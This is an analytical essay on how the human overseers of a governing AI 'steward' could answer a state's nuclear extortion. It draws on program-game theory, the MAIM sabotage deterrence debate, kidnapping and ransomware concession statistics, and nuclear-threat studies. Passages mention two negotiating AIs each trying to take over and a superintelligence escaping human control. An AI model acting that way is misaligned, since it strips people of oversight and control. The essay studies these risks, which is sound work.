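If only the first driver dares on paper, the second concedes on the road and the first gives the second 3 of his 8. If both dare on paper, they crash on the road five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, which averages −2. Neither driver does worse in any row.

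The drivers can't simply agree to call off the crash, because both would then dare. The paper game instead halves the differences between the scores for daring and swerving. On the road, daring scores 10 points less than swerving against a driver who dares and 2 points more against one who swerves. On paper, the differences are 5 and 1. Daring is therefore as tempting as before, so the drivers should make the same choices.

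The state and the overseers could try something similar with a simulated conflict. Each would give sealed instructions to a computer that both trusted. The computer would work out whether the overseers would have refused and whether the state would then have detonated its weapons, and both sides would honour the result. The state would have to hand over a weapon first, since a bluffer could otherwise write "detonate" without giving anything up.

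The hard part is deciding what happens after a simulated detonation. The outcome has to be worse for the overseers than deleting the rule, or they would always refuse, and the state has to lose something too, or it would always threaten. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's drivers meet both conditions by sometimes actually crashing, but a real nuclear explosion in a city is hardly acceptable. Instead, the overseers might lose the inspection rule and several others, while the state gives up part of its arsenal. Overseers who thought these losses too great would have no reason to join.

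Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, without side payments, paper games of this kind cannot improve a two-player game that already has two different outcomes in which neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The 72-hour case seems to have two such outcomes, peace with the rule and peace without it. In the paper's randomly generated games, side payments made improvements possible much more often, but paying an extorter is itself a concession.

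*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) proposes a different method, called renegotiation. Each side keeps its original plan but adds an instruction to switch to a less destructive outcome if the plans conflict and both sides have named the same alternative. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda illustrates this with two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and their original plans would end with one setting off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they still fail to agree and each tries to take over, but neither uses the device.

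Researchers disagree about whether capable agents would need these policies. Samin argues that such agents would seldom threaten each other, because each would see that the other's way of responding made threats unprofitable. The Center replies in its agenda that even advanced AIs might disagree about what is fair, and might lock in incompatible demands before either could see the other's. It still expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers will accidentally rule these out, for example with a strict ban on an AI ever changing its values.

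The overseers can't rely much on Samin's argument, because human leaders may misread a policy that a superintelligence would understand at once. The Center's proposals have a weakness too, because a state may demand more if it knows that a collision will do less damage. The Center acknowledges this in its agenda and says that the other side would join only if the arrangement didn't encourage higher demands. That condition is hard to check when the state decides its demands in secret.

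### Whether a hostile state would accept a substitute

A state that only wanted the inspection rule deleted would have some reason to accept a harmless substitute for attacking a city, since it would keep the same chance of success and avoid starting a war by killing a million people. But it would have to believe that the overseers feared an explosion in the desert as much as one in a city. Its original threat also worked by frightening the city's residents, and a rule about deserts would not bring them into the streets to demand a concession.

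Some states would also want the suffering as a signal to others. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that carrying out a threat shows ruthlessness and makes later threats more believable, though he expects such signals to hurt the threatener more often than they help. A desert explosion would still prove that the state had a weapon and was willing to use one up, but not that it was willing to kill. In Payne's simulations, the few nuclear threats that worked came from players who had already shown that they would follow through, so a state whose advisers resembled those players might insist on an attack that killed people.

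Sabotage offers a better chance of agreement. A state that has broken into a power station's controls could leave a harmless file as a marker instead of cutting off the electricity. The marker would prove that the state could have caused a blackout, and the state would lose its access when engineers found the file, much as it would after a real attack. Sabotage is also frequent enough for the overseers to build a record of taking markers seriously. To build that record, they would first have to make real concessions over harmless files, and a state with no interest in blackouts might then start breaking into power stations to leave markers.

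## The case that some threats are a legitimate check

All the policies above treat the threatening state as an extorter whose threats the overseers should discourage, but the state may see itself as defending its independence. Suppose it never agreed to the steward's rule, has no vote among the overseers, and cannot opt out, because the steward inspects every site on Earth. It might regard its hidden weapons as the only reason anyone still listens to it. If it is right, a policy that made every threat useless would also remove the last outside check on whoever controls the steward.

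### The self-defence argument

A state under a steward has to rely on promises that it cannot enforce. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes this point about a superintelligence that belongs to one country. It argues that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia, and that even America's allies would worry that the United States might lose control of the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a possible change from anarchy to hierarchy. States today have no ruler above them, but a country with a decisive lead in superintelligence could become one, and so could the AI itself if it escaped human control. A state that waits to see whether the promises hold may lose the ability to object.

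The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". An inspection is hardly an armed attack, although a state might fear that the steward will disarm it and leave it open to one. A defender should also normally do no more harm than necessary and direct it at whoever is causing the danger. The state in the 72-hour case does not meet the second requirement even if its fears are justified, because killing a city's residents does not stop the inspectors. It would have a much better case if it threatened to shoot down inspection aircraft over its own territory.

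Such a threat might not even be extortion. Suppose ending the inspections is worth 10 units to the state and retaliation would do it 4 units of harm. If shooting down the aircraft has a 60% chance of ending the inspections, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2, so the state would do it whether or not the overseers might concede. By the definition used here, the state is giving a warning, and a no-concessions policy will not deter it. The same threat from a weaker state with only a 30% chance of success would be extortion, because shooting down the aircraft would be worth −1 and the threat would be useful only if it frightened the overseers into conceding.

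Whether a threat is a legitimate check also depends on the state's aim. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. Only denying them to rivals resembles self-defence. A state that demands an end to inspections on its own soil could have that aim, but one that demands control of the steward's goals wants to rule other people.

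### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt to make threats against AI restrain everyone is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that March in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM is supposed to work as follows:

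1. States spy on each other's AI projects.
2. When one state sees that a rival's project could soon let the rival dominate it, it threatens to disable the project.
3. If the rival continues, the state turns to covert sabotage and cyberattacks. As a last resort, it fires missiles at the data centres.
4. Governments foresee all this and hold back, because they prefer slower progress to a wrecked project or a war.

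The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and build their successors. A country that managed this might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could sabotage today's projects, because security is lax, chip supply chains are fragile and the data centres are too big to hide easily.

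Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They want governments to tell each other beforehand which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. Data centres should be far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and inspections should help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Rivals might eventually share an off-switch. They intend the standoff to last only some years, until states can set up a system they can verify more reliably.

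Carrying out a MAIM threat can stop the project the threatener fears, whereas a country that retaliates after a nuclear attack has already lost its cities. That makes a MAIM threat closer to a warning than to extortion. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, nevertheless called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", since the country seeking total dominance is the one coercing everybody else. Both descriptions can be true, because people often defend themselves by coercing an attacker.

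In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not make clear whether they are predicting this standoff or recommending it. The difference matters here because predicting that frightened states will sabotage AI projects does not show that they have a right to.

### Whether rivals would see the danger in time

A state can stop a bid for dominance only if it notices it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the things spies can count most easily, such as chips and data centres, are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies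 to follow, and in any of a dozen or more laboratories. Spying can also raise tensions, because agents who learn how far a rival has got can steal the secrets needed to overtake it.

Arnold worries that the United States might sabotage a Chinese project that was only a national cloud-computing service, or miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and a spy agency recognizes 90% of the real ones but raises the alarm over 10% of the others. It will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects. If each side expects the other to make this mistake, each has a reason to strike first.

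Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections would reduce the danger. This is a fair answer to critics who assume that states would otherwise leave each other alone, but it doesn't settle whether rivals would let the inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be slow to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one.

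Critics also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a country can advance in steps that each seem too small to fight over. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, and argue that red lines can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

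David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years, and that states could draw an earlier line if necessary. Rendall and colleagues (2026) suggest that its early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. If so, countries are approaching the line gradually, as Wildeford and Delaney feared, and would have to agree on how little human involvement is too little.

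### Whether sabotage would work without starting a war

A country whose data centre has been wrecked can rebuild it, put the next one underground, or train its models somewhere else, as Wildeford and Delaney note. Rehman and his co-authors add that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose finishing a project is worth V to a country, and rivals would wreck it with probability p, in which case they would also do extra damage E. Carrying on is worth (1 − p)V − pE on average, and stopping is worth 0. If E is zero, carrying on is never worse than stopping. If V is 10 and p is 0.8, E must be above 2.5 before the country would do better to stop. If p is only 0.5, E must be above 10. Rivals whose sabotage is less likely to succeed therefore have to threaten more additional harm.

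Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would help even against a country that refused to stop. The country would have to spend money on protection, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions if it pressed on. They also doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences. But the obvious way to do the extra damage is to attack more than the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile threats would be left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

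Even a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and the United States would then have no reason to believe their threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that refusing to plan for sabotage would not remove the danger. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

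Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they add that either country might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI were obviously improving itself very rapidly.

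Some RAND researchers would rather make AI harder to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. This approach is almost the opposite of MAIM, which works only while every project remains vulnerable.

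### When the AI already governs

MAIM concerns projects that countries are still building, whereas the steward is already in charge. A state that objects to the steward is too late to deter anyone from building it and has to compel the overseers to undo something, which is usually harder.

Sabotaging the steward would also do much more harm than sabotaging a training run, which loses a rival money and time. If the world's medicine and electricity depend on the steward, wrecking it could kill people in every country, including the attacker's own. A state that cannot defeat the steward probably cannot wreck it either, which is why it threatens a city instead. That threat lacks what made a MAIM threat look like self-defence, because destroying the city would not remove what the state fears.

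The restraint would no longer be mutual. Under MAIM, a government that threatens its rivals' projects knows that they can threaten its own. The state in the 72-hour case has no steward, so it could interfere with everyone else's government without putting anything similar at risk. It would risk its territory and its people, but so does any country that starts a war.

The state's complaint about consent is harder to dismiss. If the steward came to power because one country won a race while others protested, those countries' objection still stands after the steward starts governing. If most of the world agreed to set it up, a lone objector has a weaker claim, although losing a vote is not the same as consenting. So overseers who accept the self-defence argument in principle can still reject the threat against the city, but they would then owe the state another way to be heard.

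### Whether granting a fair demand rewards the threat

Suppose the state is right that inspectors have been passing the layout of its air defences to a hostile neighbour. The overseers should stop the leak as soon as they confirm it, as they would if a newspaper had reported it. They can do this and still refuse to delete the inspection rule. But if the state had complained for years and the overseers acted only when it threatened a city, other states with ignored complaints would learn to make threats.

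Whether a threat pays therefore depends on what the state could have got by asking. Let r be the chance that an ordinary petition succeeds, and keep *a* for the chance that the overseers grant a demand made under threat. The state does better by threatening only when

aG − (1 − a)K > rG.

If the overseers judge every demand purely on its merits, *a* equals r, and a threat is always worse than a petition because it adds a risk of losing K. In practice, threats attract attention. If petitions succeed 20% of the time and threats 60%, with G at 10 and K at 5, a threat is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and a petition 2. The overseers then reward threats even if every demand they grant is fair.

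Granting the demand later does not by itself avoid rewarding the threat. Kennedy removed the missiles from Turkey months after the Cuban crisis, but he was still keeping his side of a bargain. Delay works only if the state gets what it would have got without threatening, and no sooner. If petitions usually take two years, a state that gets the same result in a week by making a threat has still been rewarded.

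The overseers could make this easier to check by promising a reasoned answer to every petition within six months and publishing how often peaceful petitions succeed. They could then put the threatening state's demand through the same procedure and timetable. Other states would see that the threat had gained the state nothing, provided the procedure was not a formality. If peaceful petitions almost never succeeded, the record would confirm the state's complaint.

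A harsher rule would suspend any petition whose author makes a threat. That could prolong an injustice for people who had threatened nobody, so the overseers should still hear the same petition from a peaceful state. Overseers who correct a real fault during a crisis would also be accused of giving in to blackmail, and some states would believe it. Wildeford and Delaney expect that critics could portray American negotiations over a Chinese sabotage threat as "giving in to blackmail", and that this might prevent a settlement even if it would benefit the United States.

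### Sharing control

A better petition procedure can make threats less attractive even if the overseers respond to threats as they did before. If *a* is 0.5, G is 10 and K is 5, a threat is worth 2.5. When petitions succeed 10% of the time, a petition is worth 1, so the state prefers to threaten. When they succeed 30% of the time, a petition is worth 3, so the state prefers to petition. This argument is weakened by the fact that a state can petition first and threaten if the overseers refuse.

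Giving the state a vote among the overseers would help deter threats, because the state would then have something to lose. If members forfeit their votes for making threats, and the vote is worth 3 to the state, a threat that would have gained it 2.5 instead leaves it 0.5 worse off. The drawback is that a state that loses its vote is again under a government in which it has no say.

*Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes sharing control much earlier, through a joint AI programme under multilateral oversight. It argues that states will probably recognize only in hindsight when AI became decisive, so they have an incentive to act before a rival gets there. If the founders brought likely objectors into such a programme, fewer states would have a reason to threaten the steward later. But the founders would have to agree on the programme's rules with governments that distrust each other,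 which could take longer than building it.

A small country can lose every vote, so guarantees might reassure it where having a vote would not. The founders could bar the steward from removing any country's government or favouring one country's army over another's. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might allow countries to make binding commitments, though they expect this to create opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation.

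A joint off-switch is riskier once people depend on the AI. If a third of the members could pause the steward, they could threaten, within the rules, to cut off the world's medicine until they got their way. The founders could limit the power to pausing one function in the complaining state's own territory. This seems reasonable for most functions, but a state with hidden nuclear weapons would use it to pause inspections.

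Sharing control also helps only with states that are afraid. A government that wants to conquer its neighbour will resent any steward that prevents it, and a vote would give it a say in whether the neighbour deserved protection. The overseers could try to tell the two apart by offering a remedy for the stated fear without granting the demand. For example, they could offer inspectors from countries the state trusts, who would report only banned weapons. A frightened state has some reason to accept. But if it had hidden weapons out of fear, it might refuse because, like an aggressor, it would not want the inspectors to find them. An amnesty for any weapons it declared would make the offer easier to accept. If the amnesty came with a vote, the overseers would have to offer the same vote to countries that had never built such weapons, or those countries would have a reason to build them.

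## Does refusing lead to fewer threats?

The overseers need to know whether refusing a demand, fair or not, would lead to fewer threats later. Nobody can test this on a steward. But governments have been refusing and granting kidnappers' demands for half a century, and thousands of organizations now face a similar choice over ransomware, software that locks a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment.

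### Kidnappings after a concession

In a 2012 speech, David Cohen, the US Treasury official in charge of fighting terrorist finance, said that kidnappers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons, almost certainly because they knew neither government would pay. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tested this idea on terrorist kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. One group was the United States and Britain, which publicly refuse to pay. Another was ten "Concessionaires" whose governments reportedly do pay, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Canada. The study also looked at the European Union without Britain, a group that overlaps heavily with the Concessionaires.

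Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for RAND, reports how often kidnappers won concessions for hostages from each group:

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for American hostages slightly more often than for citizens of countries known for paying ransoms. The American figure may include concessions by other governments, as well as secret American ones such as the arms sales to Iran.

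The statistical model treats kidnappings as rare events with an average monthly rate that can jump at dates inferred from the data. It also estimates how much that rate rises after kidnappers win concessions. For 2001 to 2013, Brandt and colleagues found that such concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. A country that would otherwise have had ten kidnappings a year would therefore have had about 16 to 19. For the whole period from 1978, the increase was 26% to 57%.

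These estimates support the claim that conceding attracts threats, but not the claim that refusing would stop them. Brandt and colleagues expected terrorists to keep kidnapping Americans and Britons out of grievance and for publicity.

It is also hard to say what would happen to a victim who always gave in, since even the Concessionaires' kidnappers succeeded less than a quarter of the time. The effect of concessions may not grow in proportion to their frequency. *Negotiating with Terrorists: The Costs of Compliance* (2019), which covers 1,435 hostage incidents in 125 countries, found a nonlinear relationship between the share of successful negotiations and later terrorism.

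### Who gets kidnapped

Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for RAND in 1972, finds little evidence that the American policy has reduced kidnappings. A database of terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2016 lists 356 kidnapped Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans, so the two countries with the clearest policies of refusal rank first and second. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the think tank New America, separately counts 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It concludes that there is no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

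These totals are weak evidence against deterrence because they don't account for how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach. If, hypothetically, 100,000 Americans and 40,000 French citizens had been living in dangerous places, the kidnappers would have taken 2.3 of every 1,000 Americans and 3.6 of every 1,000 French citizens. Jenkins accepts that Americans may lead the list partly because so many of them are abroad.

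RAND's early case studies avoid this problem by following individual countries over time. In September 1969 Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador, and the government freed 15 prisoners to get him back. Over the next fifteen months guerrillas kidnapped the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador. The government released 40 prisoners for the German and 70 for the Swiss.

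In 1970, Uruguay refused guerrillas' demand to release 150 prisoners. The guerrillas killed one of their American hostages and, a few months later, kidnapped the British ambassador. In Argentina the government refused, so guerrillas turned to companies, whose ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins thinks this happened mainly because the governments destroyed the groups responsible, often with great brutality, and he considers what happens to kidnappers more important than any policy on concessions. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping is fairly rare because the police usually catch the kidnappers. In the earlier formula for what a threat is worth, this is an argument for raising K, what the threatener loses if the threat fails, instead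 of lowering *a*, the chance of a concession.

Jenkins finds better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusals deter it, although he admits to being "on soft ground" here. Deterrence is harder to observe. The next three kidnappings after Brazil gave in to the first kidnappers were public, but if a group considers kidnapping an American and decides against it, usually nobody outside the group finds out.

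### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. New America and Jenkins mostly compare countries, while Brandt and colleagues ask whether kidnappings rise after kidnappers have succeeded. Concessions could encourage kidnappers to take more Westerners of every nationality, in which case refusing would give Americans little extra protection while other governments kept paying.

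A ransom policy can affect which nationalities kidnappers target only if they choose victims by nationality. Jenkins reviews a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center that found little sign that jihadist groups do. They seem to take whoever is nearby, and criminal gangs sometimes seize foreigners and sell them to terrorists. Some al-Qaeda kidnappers operated in former French colonies in North Africa, where French citizens were easier to find than Americans. A rise in French hostages there might look like the result of French ransoms even if the kidnappers had never considered whether France pays.

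Secret payments make it hard to tell which governments refuse to pay. In 2013 the leaders of the G8, a group of eight large economies, pledged not to pay ransoms to terrorists. *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) lists Germany, France and Italy as having paid millions soon afterwards. A government may also get a reputation for paying without having paid. Jenkins reports that some kidnappers believed hostage rescues were a cover for ransoms.

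Even when researchers can see what governments did, the gap between refusers and payers is modest. After 2001, kidnappers won concessions in about one American hostage case in nine and about one Concessionaire case in four. By the earlier formula, a kidnapper would target Concessionaire citizens but not Americans only if the loss from a refusal were between about 12% and 31% of the gain from a concession. If the loss were smaller, the kidnapper would target both groups, and if it were larger, neither.

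There are also too few cases to settle whether refusing leads to fewer threats. The American total averages about eight a year, and a single incident can distort a country's figures. In Loertscher and Milton's data, one kidnapping in Niger accounts for 22 Italian hostages, and two incidents account for 77 Turkish ones. Brandt and colleagues' estimates are the best available on whether conceding attracts kidnappers, but a few large incidents or misclassified payments could change them considerably.

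### What happens to people already taken

The effect of refusing on the hostages is less disputed. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, compared with 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but all four Americans it held there died. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries.

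Hatred of the United States probably explains some of this gap, since the country was bombing or fighting many of these groups. France allows a comparison within one nationality. After a failed rescue in 2010, President Nicolas Sarkozy's government resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that raid. But five of those twelve hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for actual or threatened raids, so the change in ransom policy cannot explain all twelve deaths.

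Refusing therefore seems to reduce the number of kidnappings while making each one more dangerous for the hostage. A rough calculation suggests the danger to hostages could outweigh the deterrence. Suppose jihadist groups take 100 hostages from countries that pay and free 81 of them, so that 19 die or stay in captivity. If refusing prevented the largest increase that Brandt and colleagues estimate, 87%, the groups would have taken about 53 hostages instead. If they freed only a quarter of those, 40 people would die or stay in captivity. Refusing would leave fewer people dead or captive only if the kidnappers freed nearly two thirds of their hostages without a concession.

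This calculation is unfair to refusal because it counts all the American deaths as a result of American policy and leaves out what terrorists do with the money. Jenkins notes that Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentina's could get that much from one kidnapping. A fair total would include the people killed in attacks that ransoms paid for, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

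### Ransomware victims stop paying

Ransomware provides far more cases, and the share of victims who pay appears to have fallen sharply. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put it at 78.9% in 2022, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The table shows the company's later estimates and the total that victims paid. The 2023 total comes from *Showing the Receipts* (2024), an academic study of ransomware payments, which puts the 2019 total at only $220 million.

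| Year | Share of victims who paid | Total payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 72% | over $1 billion |
| 2024 | about 63% | $892 million |
| 2025 | about 28% | $820 million so far |

Refusing does not seem to discourage threats quickly. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the number of attacks ransomware gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025. Total payments hardly changed. Chainalysis first estimated $813 million for 2024 and raised the figure as it traced more payments. It expects its 2025 total to rise in the same way, to about $900 million.

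The number of attacks rose by half, but the share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 28%, so the number who paid must have fallen by about a third. Those who did pay generally paid more. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives a median payment of $59,556, up 368% on the year before. A gang's average income per claimed attack still fell by about a third.

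Chainalysis called the falling payment rate "a major win", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. But the lower rate will deter gangs only if it makes attacks unprofitable, and it probably hasn't. Suppose an attack costs a gang $2,000 and a victim who gives in pays $60,000. The gang makes a profit as long as more than one victim in thirty pays. A fall in the payment rate from 63% to 28% reduces that profit without giving the gang a reason to stop, and it may attack more victims to make up the loss. As with kidnapping, there might have been even more attacks if victims had kept paying.

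Growth may have slowed since. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counts 1,995 victims named on gangs' websites in the first three months of 2026, up 5.3% from 1,894 a year earlier, leaving out one gang whose mass attack had inflated the 2025 figure. One quarter is too little evidence to credit the refusals.

Victims' resolve looks less dramatic in surveys. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), Sophos surveyed 2,158 organizations that had suffered an attack. Of those whose data the attackers encrypted, 48% paid, down from 56% in 2024 but well above 26% in 2020. Encryption can stop an organization from working, which gives victims a strong reason to pay, although 66% restored at least some data from backups.

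Victims whose data is stolen but not locked have less reason to pay, because they still have the data and can't be sure the thieves will delete their copy. Coveware, which helps organizations respond to attacks, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that only 15% of its clients in this position paid in the second quarter of 2026. It thinks victims have learned that criminals' promises are unreliable. When police took down the gang LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 another gang stole customer records from Klue, a software company. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate gang had samples of them.

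So some of the decline reflects how little a concession gains, more than a determination to deter the next attack. The overseers would have a similar reason to refuse a state that offered only a promise never to use the weapons it was keeping.

The gangs have adapted by looking for victims who will still pay. SecurityWeek quotes Coveware as saying that groups such as Akira and Qilin make small demands of many smaller organizations, which are easier to disrupt. Others seek larger payments. One, called Silent Ransom, stole confidential files from prominent law firms, in some cases by sending people into the offices disguised as IT staff. Its success helped raise the average payment among Coveware's clients by 176% in the second quarter of 2026, to about $1.9 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000.

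### Laws against paying

A law against paying ought to deter attackers better than a victim's own promise not to pay. The UK government has proposed to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, including hospitals, councils and schools, to make them less attractive targets. Other businesses would have to tell the government before they paid. Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026) describes the consultation, which included the ban as one of three measures. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* notes that many central government departments already cannot pay, and that the assumption that a wider ban will deter attackers "remains untested".

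Some American states have banned public bodies from paying ransoms to hackers. According to StateScoop, North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university, while Florida's excludes educational institutions. Comparing attacks on schools in the two states might show whether a ban deters attackers, provided that both states reported attacks equally well. For now there are mainly opinions about whether bans work. Government Technology reports that people who study hacking doubt that such laws reduce attacks, and StateScoop quotes a warning that attackers could move to organizations that can still pay.

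Bans can also distort the figures used to judge them. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) says that families reported fewer kidnappings after Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms. A hospital that had paid illegally would likewise have a reason not to report the attack, which would make the ban look more successful than it was.

### States that detain foreigners

A state that arrests foreigners to trade them is closer to the state in the 72-hour case than any gang is. It knows its prisoners' nationality, it usually wants something from a particular government, and the police cannot arrest it. It therefore has good reason to consider whether that government has made deals before.

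In December 2022 the United States freed Viktor Bout, a Russian arms dealer, in exchange for Brittney Griner, an American basketball player whom Russia had imprisoned. Mertes and colleagues suggest that public support from influential people may have directly affected the decision. Less than four months later Russia arrested Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist, whom it released in a larger exchange in August 2024. Iran had similarly arrested Xiyue Wang, an American graduate student, in 2016, about seven months after a deal freed Jason Rezaian.

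The arrests that followed the Griner exchange are what defenders of refusal would expect. But Russia had also arrested the American Paul Whelan in 2018, years before the exchange, and its relations with the United States had collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine. A few arrests are too little evidence to tell whether the exchange encouraged the next one, though the deal with Russia did not end the practice.

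### From many small threats to a few large ones

Refusing should work better for the overseers than it has for governments dealing with kidnappers. If Washington refuses to pay, a kidnapper can still hope for money from the hostage's family, an employer or another government. Only the overseers can delete the inspection rule, so a state they refuse cannot turn to anyone else. Their record would also be clearer. The United States has treated terrorists, ordinary criminals, hijackers and enemy armies differently, and Jenkins doubts that kidnappers understand the distinctions. The overseers could have a single policy, and everyone would see whether the steward's rules had changed.

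The overseers would also keep most of the benefit of their own refusals, because a state that wants to change the steward has to come back to them. A company that refuses to pay a ransomware gang bears the whole loss, while any deterrence is spread across thousands of other possible victims. The overseers therefore have more reason than a company to accept a loss now for the sake of their reputation.

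On the other hand, a ransomware gang can learn within weeks that victims have stopped paying, whereas the overseers might face only one or two serious threats in a generation. Suppose conceding would bring an average of two threats in fifty years and refusing would bring one. If threats arrive independently, overseers who concede have a 41% chance of seeing no more than one, and overseers who refuse have a 26% chance of seeing at least two. After fifty years, the worse policy could easily look like the better one. States would also struggle to learn from so short a record, and would probably rely more on what the overseers said and on which overseers currently held office.

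How much deterrence the overseers need also depends on the stakes. An 87% increase in threats is far below the fivefold increase that would justify refusing in the earlier example of a threatened city. If overseers always conceded, threats might rise by much more than 87%, especially since a concession could give other states the means to make threats, but the size of that increase can't be estimated from the kidnapping data.

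Public opinion would make a firm policy hard to sustain. Mertes and colleagues surveyed 1,547 people in three studies and found that telling people about the benefits of concessions increased support for them. A hostile state could increase support in the same way by addressing the residents of the city it was threatening.

Jenkins found that catching kidnappers matters more than refusing their demands. This suggests that the overseers would gain more from improving the steward's chances of finding hidden weapons than from announcing a stricter policy. But the steward may be unable to disarm a nuclear state before it fires, whereas police can break up a kidnapping gang without putting a city at risk.

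## How nuclear threats have fared

In the 72-hour case, much depends on whether the state would detonate its weapons after a refusal. Kidnappings and ransomware attacks are little help in predicting that, but governments have been making nuclear threats since 1945. Political scientists who have counted these threats disagree about how often they work, largely because they define them differently.

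### Threats by states that have the bomb

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), covers 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each case, one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Because states made some threats jointly, the data contain 242 pairs of threatener and target. The threatener had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force.

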